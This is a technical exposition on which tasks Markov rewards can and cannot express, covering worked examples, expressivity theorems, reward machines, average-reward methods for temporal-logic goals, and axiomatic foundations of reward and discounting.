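Suppose a hospital robot makes deliveries along two corridors, A and B. At every step, including the first, a fair coin toss decides which corridor it uses, whatever it did before. In each corridor it can keep left or keep right. The staff can get used to either habit, but they repeatedly collide with a robot that keeps left in one corridor and right in the other. Two of the four deterministic policies are therefore acceptable: left in both corridors and right in both.

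Each corridor has half of the occupancy under every policy. At γ = 0.9, a policy's value is therefore 10 × ½ = 5 times the sum of the rewards for its two choices. Writing the choice in corridor A first, the values are

V(left, left) = 5[R(A, left) + R(B, left)]
V(right, right) = 5[R(A, right) + R(B, right)]
V(left, right) = 5[R(A, left) + R(B, right)]
V(right, left) = 5[R(A, right) + R(B, left)]

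The top two lines contain the same four rewards as the bottom two, so

V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left)

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the task, even in the weaker sense. For example, a reward of 1 for keeping left and 0.9 for keeping right gives left in both corridors a value of 10 and right in both a value of 9, but each mixture has a value of 9.5.

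Abel and colleagues use the version in which the acceptable policies take opposite actions in the two states. Swapping the names of the two actions in one state turns either version into the other. In the same environment, they also find a task of each of the other kinds that no Markov reward can express. One is an ordering of policies that puts the two acceptable ones above the other two. For courses of two steps, the same four rewards appear on both sides of the equation, with the second-step rewards multiplied by γ.

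If the designer rejects only the policy that keeps right in both corridors, a reward can meet the weaker definition but not the stricter one. The equation implies that if the three acceptable policies had equal values, the fourth would have the same value. But a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right meets the weaker definition, because it gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5 and 5 and the unacceptable one a value of 0.

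The failure does not depend on how often the agent visits each state. Suppose an agent walks through four rooms arranged in a ring. In each room it can go clockwise or anticlockwise, and its task is to go all the way round in either direction. Two of the 16 deterministic policies do this. The other 14 make the agent turn back somewhere, so it ends up moving back and forth between two rooms.

Suppose some reward ranked both ways of going round above the other 14 policies. If one of the two were not optimal from every room, changing its action in some single room would improve it without lowering its value anywhere. But the changed policy turns back in that room, so it should be worse. Both ways of going round must therefore be optimal from every room. Then moving in either direction is an optimal action in every room, so every policy that turns back is optimal too, which contradicts the ranking.

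Abel and colleagues give a similar example. On a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction. They also point out that changing γ or the transition probabilities would not make their two-state task expressible. The argument about single changes explains why. A reward can put two acceptable policies above all the unacceptable ones only if a chain of acceptable policies links them, each differing from the next in one state.

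### Testing whether a reward exists

Checking by hand whether a Markov reward can express a task soon becomes impractical, but Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds such a reward or shows that none exists.

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first lists their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It then calculates each policy's expected discounted visits to every state and action, which give the policy's value as a linear function of the unknown rewards. Finally, it finds rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and every neighbour a value at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If the largest ε is positive, these rewards express the task.

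For the robot, each mixed policy is a neighbour of both acceptable policies. The constraints require the two acceptable policies to have equal values and each mixed policy to have a value at least ε lower. The values of the two mixed policies would then sum to at least 2ε less than those of the two acceptable policies. But the two sums are equal, so ε cannot be positive.

Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be made optimal by improving it one state at a time. Improvements that start from an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be a neighbour and therefore worse, so the optimum they reach is acceptable. Improvements that start from an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour before they reach this optimum, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some neighbour. With four states and three actions, each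 acceptable policy has at most 8 neighbours, out of 81 deterministic policies.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, but the description can be very long because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The result requires rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a given ordering of policies is expressible is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

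The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities. A designer who is unsure which of several environments the agent will face can combine the constraints from each and look for one reward that works in all of them. Such a reward may not exist, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately. In one of the paper's examples, two environments have the same two main states, but the actions for staying and switching are interchanged. The acceptable policies are those that take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In one environment this leads the agent to stay in the first state, and in the other to stay in the second. A reward that depends only on the state cannot favour both outcomes.

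To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. They ran the algorithm on 200 sets at each setting, varying the number of states and actions, γ, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the sets and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly all settings, and more sets met the weaker definition than the stricter one. The clearest trend was that fewer sets were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more, as the argument about single changes would suggest. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples, but these results do not give a failure rate for tasks that people actually want done, because people do not choose acceptable policies at random.

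A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm designs. The environment was a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moves in a direction that cannot make it slip into the fire, and relies on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, soon found an acceptable policy under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from both acceptable ones, because that reward makes other policies optimal. The designed reward had an advantage, since calculating it requires knowing the acceptable policies and the transitions beforehand.

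### Several objectives, risk and what is possible

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three families of tasks that people care about. It usually requires a reward to reproduce a complete ordering of the policies, including randomized ones. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

They also give an exact condition for the less demanding case in which only the optimal policies matter. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. For the robot, both left and right would have to be on the list in both corridors, so the mixtures would be optimal too. The condition also means that no reward can make a randomized policy, such as playing rock, paper and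 scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one.

Each task in the first family has several objectives, which have separate Markov rewards but the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on these objectives' values only if some weighted sum of their rewards also reproduces it. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis used, but it assumes less because it involves only the probability distributions that policies can produce in the given environment.

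Suppose an agent looks after two patients. At each step it helps one of them, and that patient's objective receives a reward of 1. The designer ranks policies by the value for the worse-off patient. At γ = 0.9, always helping the same patient gives values of 10 and 0, so it scores 0. Tossing a coin at each step gives values of 5 and 5, so it scores 5. There is only one state, so a Markov reward assigns one number to helping each patient. Under any such reward, the coin toss's value is the average of the values of always helping one patient and always helping the other, so it cannot exceed both. A Markov reward can express this kind of ranking only when one objective has the lowest value under every policy, because then the others never affect the ranking.

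A designer may also want to maximize safety first and use speed only to break ties. No Markov reward produces this ranking of policies unless the two objectives rank all policies identically, rank them in exactly opposite orders, or do not distinguish between any policies.

Requiring a policy to reach a minimum value under each of several rewards can express more than requiring it to maximize one reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shuwa Miura proved this in 2022 for tasks that divide policies into good and bad ones. The rewards and minimums express such a task if every good policy meets all the minimums and every bad policy misses at least one.

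This solves the robot's problem for deterministic policies, using two rewards. The first gives −1 for keeping left in corridor A and −1 for keeping right in corridor B, and the second gives −1 for each of the opposite choices. Suppose the designer requires a value of at least −5 under both. The two acceptable policies, which keep to the same side in both corridors, score −5 under each reward and pass. A policy that keeps left in one corridor and right in the other scores −10 under one of the rewards and fails. But a robot that tosses a coin in every corridor also scores −5 under both rewards and passes, even though it keeps switching sides.

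The next family of tasks involves risk. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists describe such people with a concave utility function, which gives each extra unit less weight than the one before. If utility is the square root of the total, the guaranteed 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66. But a person who has already collected 100 would accept the gamble, because its expected utility is then 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the guaranteed 5. The right choice therefore depends on past rewards, which a Markov reward cannot depend on.

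Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and the returns of two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root, the logarithm, or any other curved increasing function of another reward's return.

The proof compares a step with the lowest reward, a step with the highest and any step in between, for example with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3. When γ is at least 0.5, some sequence of 0s and 1s gives the 1s exactly 30% of the total discount weight, so it has the same return as a constant reward of 0.3. The second reward must preserve this tie, so its value for the middle step must also be 30% of the way from its lowest value to its highest.

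Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its condition on γ. It does need some lower limit. At γ = 0.3, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the first step where two reward sequences differ decides which has the higher return, because the rewards at that step differ by at least 1 and later steps can make up at most 2 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.86. Changing the middle reward from 1 to 1.1 reduces the smallest difference to 0.9, which is still more than 0.86, so every comparison stays the same. Yet the new return is not a multiple of the old one plus a constant. Designers rarely choose such a low γ.

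The premise that any step can follow any other is more important. If an environment branches like a tree and gives its only reward at the end, the designer can set that reward to the utility of the outcome. The difficulty arises when rewards accumulate, so methods for optimising risk-sensitive goals have to track more than the expected return.

Skalse and Abate call the last family modal tasks, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. For example, a warehouse robot may have to avoid any room from which it could not return to its charger. In a known building, the designer can express this with an ordinary reward by listing those rooms and penalizing the robot for entering them. If someone later installs a one-way door, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all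 environments unless the task's reference to what is possible makes no difference.

This failure is weaker than the robot's in the corridors, since a reward does exist. Skalse and Abate reply that constructing it requires a model of the environment, while the purpose of reinforcement learning is to act in unknown environments. They sketch, but have not tested, an alternative in which the agent learns a second value function for how easily it could return, and the reward depends on that value.

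### Adding memory to the state

The main reply to these results is that the designer may have chosen too small a state. If the state includes the whole history, any reward for the latest step is Markov, and often a small amount of memory is enough. A convenient way to add memory is a reward machine, which has a finite number of states, moves between them in response to what happens in the environment, and determines the reward for each step. Combining the environment and the machine gives a larger Markov decision process, called their product, in which each state pairs an environment state with a machine state. The reward is Markov in the product, so ordinary learning algorithms apply.

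For the hospital robot, the machine needs three states: "no choice yet", "left first" and "right first". The first delivery earns nothing, and each later one earns 1 if the robot keeps to the side it chose first. The product has six states. At γ = 0.9, always keeping left and always keeping right both have a value of 9. The mixtures earn a reward at half of the later steps on average, so their value is 4.5.

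Only the reward requires memory. The acceptable policies do not, since a robot that always keeps left does not have to know what it did before. The learning algorithm still has to observe the machine's state, because otherwise the same delivery would earn different rewards for no visible reason.

The same method works for the ring of rooms, where the machine records the direction of the last move and rewards the agent for repeating it.

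Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that their question concerns an environment whose states are already fixed. Allowing the reward to depend on history also makes learning harder, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A machine with few states avoids most of this difficulty, but a machine that stores ten separate yes-or-no facts needs 1,024 states, and the product of environment and machine then has 1,024 times as many states as the environment alone.

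A designer who can change the state can use the theorem to diagnose it. If the linear program finds no reward, the state is missing something that the task depends on, but the theorem does not identify what.

### Tasks over infinite time

Some tasks concern an entire infinite trajectory, such as visiting a charger again and again forever. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such tasks. Its formulas describe a trajectory by combining facts about single steps with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". For example, "always eventually at the charger" means that the agent visits the charger infinitely often.

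Omega-regular goals are a broader class that includes every goal in this logic. They are the goals that a Büchi automaton, a kind of finite machine, can recognize. The automaton reads a sequence of events step by step and accepts the sequence if it takes the automaton through marked transitions infinitely often. The automaton can provide the finite memory for a reward machine, and giving a reward of 1 for each marked transition seems natural.

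Discounting can make an agent prefer a route that fails its goal. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. One passes ten chargers in its first ten steps and ends in a sealed room without a charger. The other is a loop of three rooms with a charger in the first. Only the loop satisfies "always eventually at the charger". With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.9, the sealed route has a value of 6.51 and the loop has a value of 3.69, so the agent chooses the sealed route. The sealed route still has the higher value at γ = 0.95 (8.03 against 7.01), but the loop has the higher value at γ = 0.96 (8.68 against 8.38).

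A high enough γ therefore works here, but a longer row of chargers would require a higher γ. The threshold depends on the environment, which the agent may not know, as with the Blackwell discount factor. The average reward ranks the routes correctly without a threshold, since it is 0 for the sealed route and 1/3 for the loop.

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a learning method for an agent that never restarts. Earlier methods for omega-regular goals mostly used discounted rewards and periodically returned the agent to its starting state. This approach suits a game with many rounds better than a machine that must run indefinitely.

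The new method covers absolute liveness goals, meaning goals for which a successful run stays successful when any finite beginning is added to it. "Eventually always in room A" is such a goal, since time spent elsewhere at the beginning does no harm. "Never enter the server room" is not, because an added beginning could include an entry. The restriction suits the average reward, which is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often.

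Average-reward learning algorithms typically need an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Even if the environment has this property, its product with the automaton may not. Suppose the goal is to eventually either stay in room A forever or stay out of it forever. The automaton has to commit to one of the two and cannot switch afterward. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset, with a negative reward c, that returns the automaton to its initial state. Resets make every state of the product reachable from every other.

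The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. If a policy resets on a share p of its steps, it earns at most 1 on each other step, so its average reward is at most pc + (1 − p). Let p_min be a positive lower bound on p across all policies that keep resetting and have no additional memory. If c is below −1/p_min, every such policy has a negative average, while a policy that stops resetting has an average of at least 0. The best policy therefore resets only finitely often. If its average is positive, it passes through marked transitions forever and satisfies the goal with probability 1. If its average is 0, no policy can satisfy the goal. For a suitable c, a known algorithm for average rewards converges to such a policy without first estimating the transition probabilities.

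Kazemi and colleagues report that in their experiments the method reliably found optimal policies in the continuing setting, even where earlier approaches failed. The designer still has to guess how large a penalty is enough, because p_min also depends on the unknown environment.

The guarantee covers only policies whose choices depend only on the current state of the product. A policy with unlimited memory can fail the task and still earn the same average reward as one that succeeds. Suppose the goal is "eventually always in room A" and the agent stays there for one step and resets, then for two steps and resets, then for three, and so on. The resets become so rare that they do not affect the average, but the agent fails the goal because it keeps leaving the room. Kazemi and colleagues give a two-state example of this behavior.

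### What added memory cannot repair

Memory records what has happened in one course of events. It cannot help if the task depends on something else, or if the way of adding up the rewards loses the relevant difference. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating a goal. They say that one can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settle the question for all 289 ordered pairs, considering only policies that depend on the current state. Five of the 17 show the main trade-offs:

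| Way of stating the goal | What ranks the policies | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted return | Keeping to one side, either side |
| Reward machine | The same, with finite memory | Leaving home at some time, no matter when |
| Average reward | Long-run reward per step | Any that depends on the first few steps alone |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement is true | First, second and third place for three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
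| Any function of the whole course of events | Expected value of that function | At least an even chance of success, and indifference above that |

Discounting limits what reward machines can express. Suppose an agent at home leaves with probability p at each step, and the goal is only that it leaves eventually. For any positive p it leaves with probability 1, and for p = 0 it never does. So all positive values of p should rank equally, and p = 0 should rank lower. But under any reward machine, discounted value changes continuously with p, so if it is the same for every positive p, it must be the same at p = 0. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on leaving gives a value of 1 for p = 1 but about 0.09 for p = 0.01. Ranking by average reward, with a reward of 1 at each step after leaving, gives the right order.

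The task in the last row of the table can't be expressed even by a function of the whole course of events, so adding memory doesn't help. Suppose one action always succeeds, another succeeds half of the time and a third succeeds a quarter of the time. The designer wants at least an even chance of success and is indifferent to any improvement beyond that. If success is worth x and failure y, a tie between the first two actions means x = (x + y)/2, so x = y. The third action then ties with them too, although the designer considers it worse. The preference depends on the probability of success across many possible courses of events, which can't be read from any single course. It also violates the independence axiom, because the designer is indifferent between certain success and an even chance, but when both chances are halved, prefers one half to one quarter.

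For the same reason, a Markov reward cannot express the task of looking after the worse-off of two patients if "worse-off" refers to expected values. Tossing a coin at the start and helping only the chosen patient gives each patient an expected value of 5, even though one will get all the help and the other none. If the designer instead wants neither patient to be neglected in any actual course of events, memory does help, because the machine can record who has received help.

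Despite such a failure, the return can keep all the information about the course of events. With rewards of 0 and 1 and γ = 1/3, every sequence of rewards has a different return, because later rewards are too small in total to cancel the first difference between two sequences. Subramani and colleagues use this idea to prove that any function of the whole course of events can be written as some function of the discounted return. The return then encodes the entire history, but the function that decodes it may give very different values for nearly equal returns, so it offers an algorithm little guidance. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ways of stating a goal is practical to optimise in general.

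A formula that gives each policy one real number cannot represent some strict priorities. If safety can take any value in a range and speed breaks ties, each safety level needs its own gap between the numbers for slow and fast policies, which is impossible for the same reason as in Basu and Mitra's theorem. Comparing policies by safety first and then by speed works, but it no longer maximizes a single reward.

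Other tasks need infinite memory. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, an agent earns 1 per step by staying in one state and 0 otherwise, but it must also visit a second state infinitely often. The goal is to earn the highest average reward while meeting this requirement. An agent with finite memory must spend some positive share of its steps visiting the second state, so its average stays below 1. An agent that waits longer before each successive visit still makes infinitely many visits, but its average reaches 1 in the limit. No finite-memory policy is therefore optimal, although one can come arbitrarily close. For example, a policy that stays for 198 rewarded steps between visits averages 198/200, or 0.99.

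More memory does not help with modal tasks either. A record of where the warehouse robot has been is not enough to determine whether it could get back to its charger from a room it has never entered. That depends on the doors, so a reward that is correct in every building must take the doors as an input.

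## Axioms that reduce preferences to reward and discount

No Markov reward could express the hospital robot's preferences. Three papers examine which preferences a Markov reward can express. All three start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which gives each whole course of events a utility, and study extra axioms under which this utility can be broken into a number for each step.

Bowling and colleagues point out that, even without extra axioms, one can define the reward for a step as the change in utility from adding that step to the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total by construction, but each depends on everything that came before, so whoever assigns them must remember the full history. The extra axioms remove this dependence.

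### Preferences over states and plans

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considers preferences over prospects. A prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and the policy may depend on the history. He rejects preferences over trajectories alone because it would be unclear whether to judge an agent that risked a disaster and escaped it by what happened or by what could have happened. He also rejects preferences over policies alone because the ranking would depend on where the agent starts.

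Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier history. He then adds three axioms to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies produce the same process from a state, they are equally good there. What a policy would do in places it never reaches makes no difference.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its plans for after an action the same way before the action as just after it, when chance has not yet picked the next state.
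- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

Ranking policies by average reward violates horizon continuity. In the round-trip example, an agent that takes long trips for a while and then short trips forever has a gain of 1, no matter how late it switches, but an agent that always takes long trips has a gain of 4/3.

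The derivation takes one state s and one action a at a time. Each plan Π for afterwards now has two utilities. One is U(s, aΠ), the utility before the action of taking a and then following Π. The other is the expected utility of Π after the action. By dynamic consistency, both rank all plans the same way, including plans that toss a coin between other plans. Two von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit. So there must be a number R(s, a) and a positive number Γ(s, a) such that

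U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) U(s′, Π)

This is a Bellman equation in which the reward is the constant added by a change of scale and the discount Γ is the multiplier. The argument does not link the constants for different actions, so the discount can vary with the state and the action. It also does not require Γ to be below 1, because horizon continuity only requires that later rewards eventually stop mattering.

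### The cliff example

Pitis shows with an example that a fixed γ can be too restrictive. An agent walks forever along a cliff with low, middle and high paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying forever on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. The paper's table also lists some plans with jumps, and the values that result from a fixed γ of 0.9.

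| Plan | Utility | Value at fixed γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, jump after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

The plans with jumps determine the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step along the high path must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and each step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Following a path forever is worth ten times its reward per step, so the high path is valued at −30 and the middle path at −20. Their true utilities are 50 and 0, so the order is reversed. The same happens with any other discount factor γ. The rewards per step are then 60 − 70γ and 70 − 80γ, which differ by 10(1 − γ), so following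 the middle path forever is always valued 10 higher.

No fixed γ fits both paths. On the high path, jumping one step late (60) is as good as a 1/2 chance of jumping at once (70) and otherwise never jumping (50). On the middle path, jumping one step late (70) is as good as a 7/8 chance of jumping at once (80) and otherwise never jumping (0). With a fixed γ, the chance of jumping at once in these gambles would be γ on both paths, because a step of delay would multiply the difference in value between jumping and never jumping by γ.

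The utilities satisfy all seven axioms. One way to produce them is to give each step on the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 1/2, each step on the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount of 7/8, and each step on the low path a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.9.

A designer who can add states could still use a fixed γ of 0.9. The designer would pretend that each step along the high path has a 44% chance of leading to a final state without rewards, which would reduce the weight of later rewards there to 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5. The example therefore rules out a fixed γ only for the three given states and their actual transitions.

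This device cannot produce a discount above 1, which Pitis also allows. He changes the example so that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips down to the middle path half of the time, and he raises the discount for this step from 0.5 to 1.2. If the agent jumps to the low path as soon as it slips, its utility satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives 182.5. If the agent never slipped, the weighted rewards would grow without limit, but the probability of this is 0.

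Earlier work in economics concluded that the discount cannot exceed 1, assuming that every conceivable course of events has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Pitis replies that some conceivable courses of events cannot happen, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening move over and over. An agent does not need preferences about them.

### Correct at the optimum, wrong elsewhere

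Pitis also proves that for every γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives optimal state and action values equal to the true utilities of acting optimally from there. Solving the optimal Bellman equation for the reward gives this function, which is used in the right-hand column of the table. An agent that finds the best policy under this reward correctly jumps down to the low path as fast as possible.

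The reward is calculated from plans that are optimal after their first step. For a plan that keeps making the same mistake, the fixed-γ process has to extrapolate, and it applies 0.9 where the true discount is 1/2 or 7/8. For a plan that stays in one state, Pitis's general formula for the error simplifies to

true loss = (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ) × apparent loss

where a loss is the shortfall from the best plan available in that state. Staying on the high path and staying on the middle path both have an apparent loss of 100. The true loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 on the high path and 0.8 × 100 = 80 on the middle path.

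This matters for an agent that never reaches the optimum. Suppose an agent has not yet learned the second jump, so it stays on the middle path once it gets there. On the high path, the fixed-γ values are −30 for staying and −20 for jumping, so it jumps. With the varying discounts and a reward of −2 for the jump, staying is worth 50 and jumping is worth −2, so it stays. The agent corrects this mistake if it later learns the second jump, but if training ends first, it is worse off for having maximized its reward. A designer who uses value to choose between two partly trained agents can make the same mistake.

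Pitis thinks general-purpose preferences may be so complex that no intelligent agent ever acts optimally on them. He suggests giving the agent the discount Γ as well as the reward, or first choosing among goals and then using a separate Markov decision process for each. But Γ is hard to specify directly, because raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by 11%, and the right discount also depends on how long a step lasts.

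### Removing the multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derive nearly the same formula from a single extra axiom. They consider preferences over lotteries of finite courses of events. Their axiom, memorylessness, says that if two futures start from the same state, putting the same past in front of both does not change which one is better. Comparing the utilities with and without one earlier step t again gives two scales for the same ranking, so

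u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ), with m(t) > 0

Here τ is any course of events that can follow t, t·τ is t followed by τ, and an empty course has a utility of 0. Each step has a reward r and a multiplier m that applies to everything after it.

Because of the multiplier, one sequence can be worse than another even if each of its parts is preferred. Suppose a rich starter has a reward of 2 but dulls the appetite, so its multiplier is 1/2, while a soup has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. For dessert, cake is worth 5 and fruit is worth 4. The diner prefers cake to fruit after either starter, as memorylessness requires, and prefers the rich starter to the soup if there is no dessert. But the rich starter with cake is worth 2 + 1/2 × 5 = 4.5, less than the soup with fruit, which is worth 1 + 4 = 5.

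A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out. It extends memorylessness, which concerns changing the past of two whole lotteries, to cover a past that occurs in only one branch of each. Suppose one lottery gives τ₁·L with probability p and N otherwise, another gives τ₁·M with probability p and K otherwise, and the first is at least as good as the second. Then replacing τ₁ with another past τ₂ in both lotteries must not change the preference.

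To see why this removes the multiplier, start with an even chance of τ or nothing. It is obviously as good as an even chance of nothing or τ. By additivity, we can put t in front of τ on one side and in front of "nothing" on the other. An even chance of t·τ or nothing is then as good as an even chance of t or τ. In utilities,

r(t) + m(t) u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not 0.

Additivity therefore removes all discounting, including discounting at a constant rate. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a chance of stopping after each step can restore discounting, which makes γ part of the environment. They admit that the axiom is hard to interpret and suggest checking one of its consequences, which is that if part of a course of events is already fixed, it should be possible to optimise the rest while ignoring that part.

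Under an even stronger axiom, any two courses of events are equally good if they start and end in the same states. Utility is then the potential of the final state minus the potential of the initial state, which is also the total that potential-based shaping adds when γ is 1. This axiom suits chess and freestyle swimming but not gymnastics, where the movements themselves earn points.

### Temporal γ-indifference

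Bowling and colleagues include the discount in the axiom itself. For a step t and two lotteries A and B over finite histories, let t·A be the lottery A with t placed in front. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for some function γ(t) between 0 and 1 and for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

where ∼ means that the two sides are equally good. If γ(t) = 1, each side is a fair coin toss between A and B, with t in front of one of them. The person does not mind which one t delays, even if A is much better than B. If γ(t) = 0.9, the odds are 10 to 9 in favour of the delayed lottery, which makes up for the delay.

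The axiom is simpler in terms of utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting t in front of any two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). The longer version mentions only preferences, so one can test it on someone without assuming that they have utilities.

The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

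u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and the expected value of u ranks all lotteries correctly. To derive the formula from the axioms, let A be the history h and B the empty history, whose utility is 0. Then u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t) u(h), and r(t) is simply u(t).

Given the other four axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number.

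| Derivation | Preferences over | Added to the four axioms | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | States with policies | Unrealisable actions, dynamic consistency, horizon continuity | Γ(s, a), can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite courses of events | Memorylessness | m(t), can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite courses of events | Additivity | 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | γ(t), from 0 to 1 |

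No row gives the usual constant γ below 1. A constant γ is a special case in which every step reduces later differences by the same factor, and a designer who uses it makes an additional assumption.

The hospital robot violates temporal γ-indifference. After it has kept left, keeping left again is better than keeping right, and after it has kept right, keeping right again is better. The axiom does not allow this, because multiplying a difference by a non-negative number cannot reverse its sign.

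Applying the theorem to the reward hypothesis requires an interpretation of the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) summarizes the interpretation in two assumptions: a goal is a preference relation over possible outcomes, and a reward captures the goal if the values it produces rank agents in the same order as the preferences do.

Formally, one policy is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good as the other's at every length beyond some point. Like the overtaking criterion, this rule ranks policies with higher gain above those with lower gain but leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Preferences can therefore be complete over finite histories without being complete over policies.

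### Incommensurable goods

The completeness axiom requires a judgement about every pair of outcomes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan question whether a walk on the beach and a breakfast have a common measure. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

A small improvement can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent between a walk and a breakfast will choose the breakfast if it comes with better coffee, while someone who can't compare them may still be undecided. No reward function can represent the person who stays undecided, because it would have to give the two options equal values, and any bonus would then break the tie.

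One reply is that an agent must act, so the designer can use any reward that agrees with the comparisons the person does make. This produces workable behaviour, but the reward then contains judgements that nobody made. Another option is to drop the completeness axiom, as the economist Robert Aumann did in his 1962 utility theory.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue from biology that completeness fails. Evolution produces organisms suited to different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. They describe an organism's ultimate goal, to survive and reproduce, as a threshold to meet rather than a quantity to maximize.

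The first point is plausible, but it concerns an outside observer ranking organisms, while the axiom concerns one agent ranking its own outcomes. The second point does not show that completeness fails, because a threshold still ranks every pair of definite outcomes. An outcome that meets the threshold is better than one that doesn't, and two outcomes on the same side of it are tied, which completeness allows.

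### Independence and survival limits

Hamidi and Deacon have a better argument against independence. They concede that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, does not rule out a single reward, because a formula can combine the drives into one number and the state can include whatever changes their relative importance. But they see a limit on risk as a different kind of goal.

Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but must keep its probability of dying at or below 2%. It has three options:

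| Option | Food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious foraging | 3 | 2% |
| Bold foraging | 10 | 4% |
| Staying in the burrow | 0 | 0% |

Cautious foraging is better than bold foraging because bold foraging exceeds the risk limit. If a storm keeps the animal in its burrow with probability 1/2, planning to forage cautiously gives an average of 1.5 units of food at a 1% risk, and planning to forage boldly gives 5 units at a 2% risk. The bold plan is now better because it gives more food and its risk is within the limit. Mixing both options with the same alternative, staying in the burrow, has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

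Continuity fails as well. Staying in the burrow ranks between cautious and bold foraging, so continuity requires some mixture of the two to be as good as staying. But cautious foraging already reaches the limit, so any mixture that includes bold foraging exceeds it.

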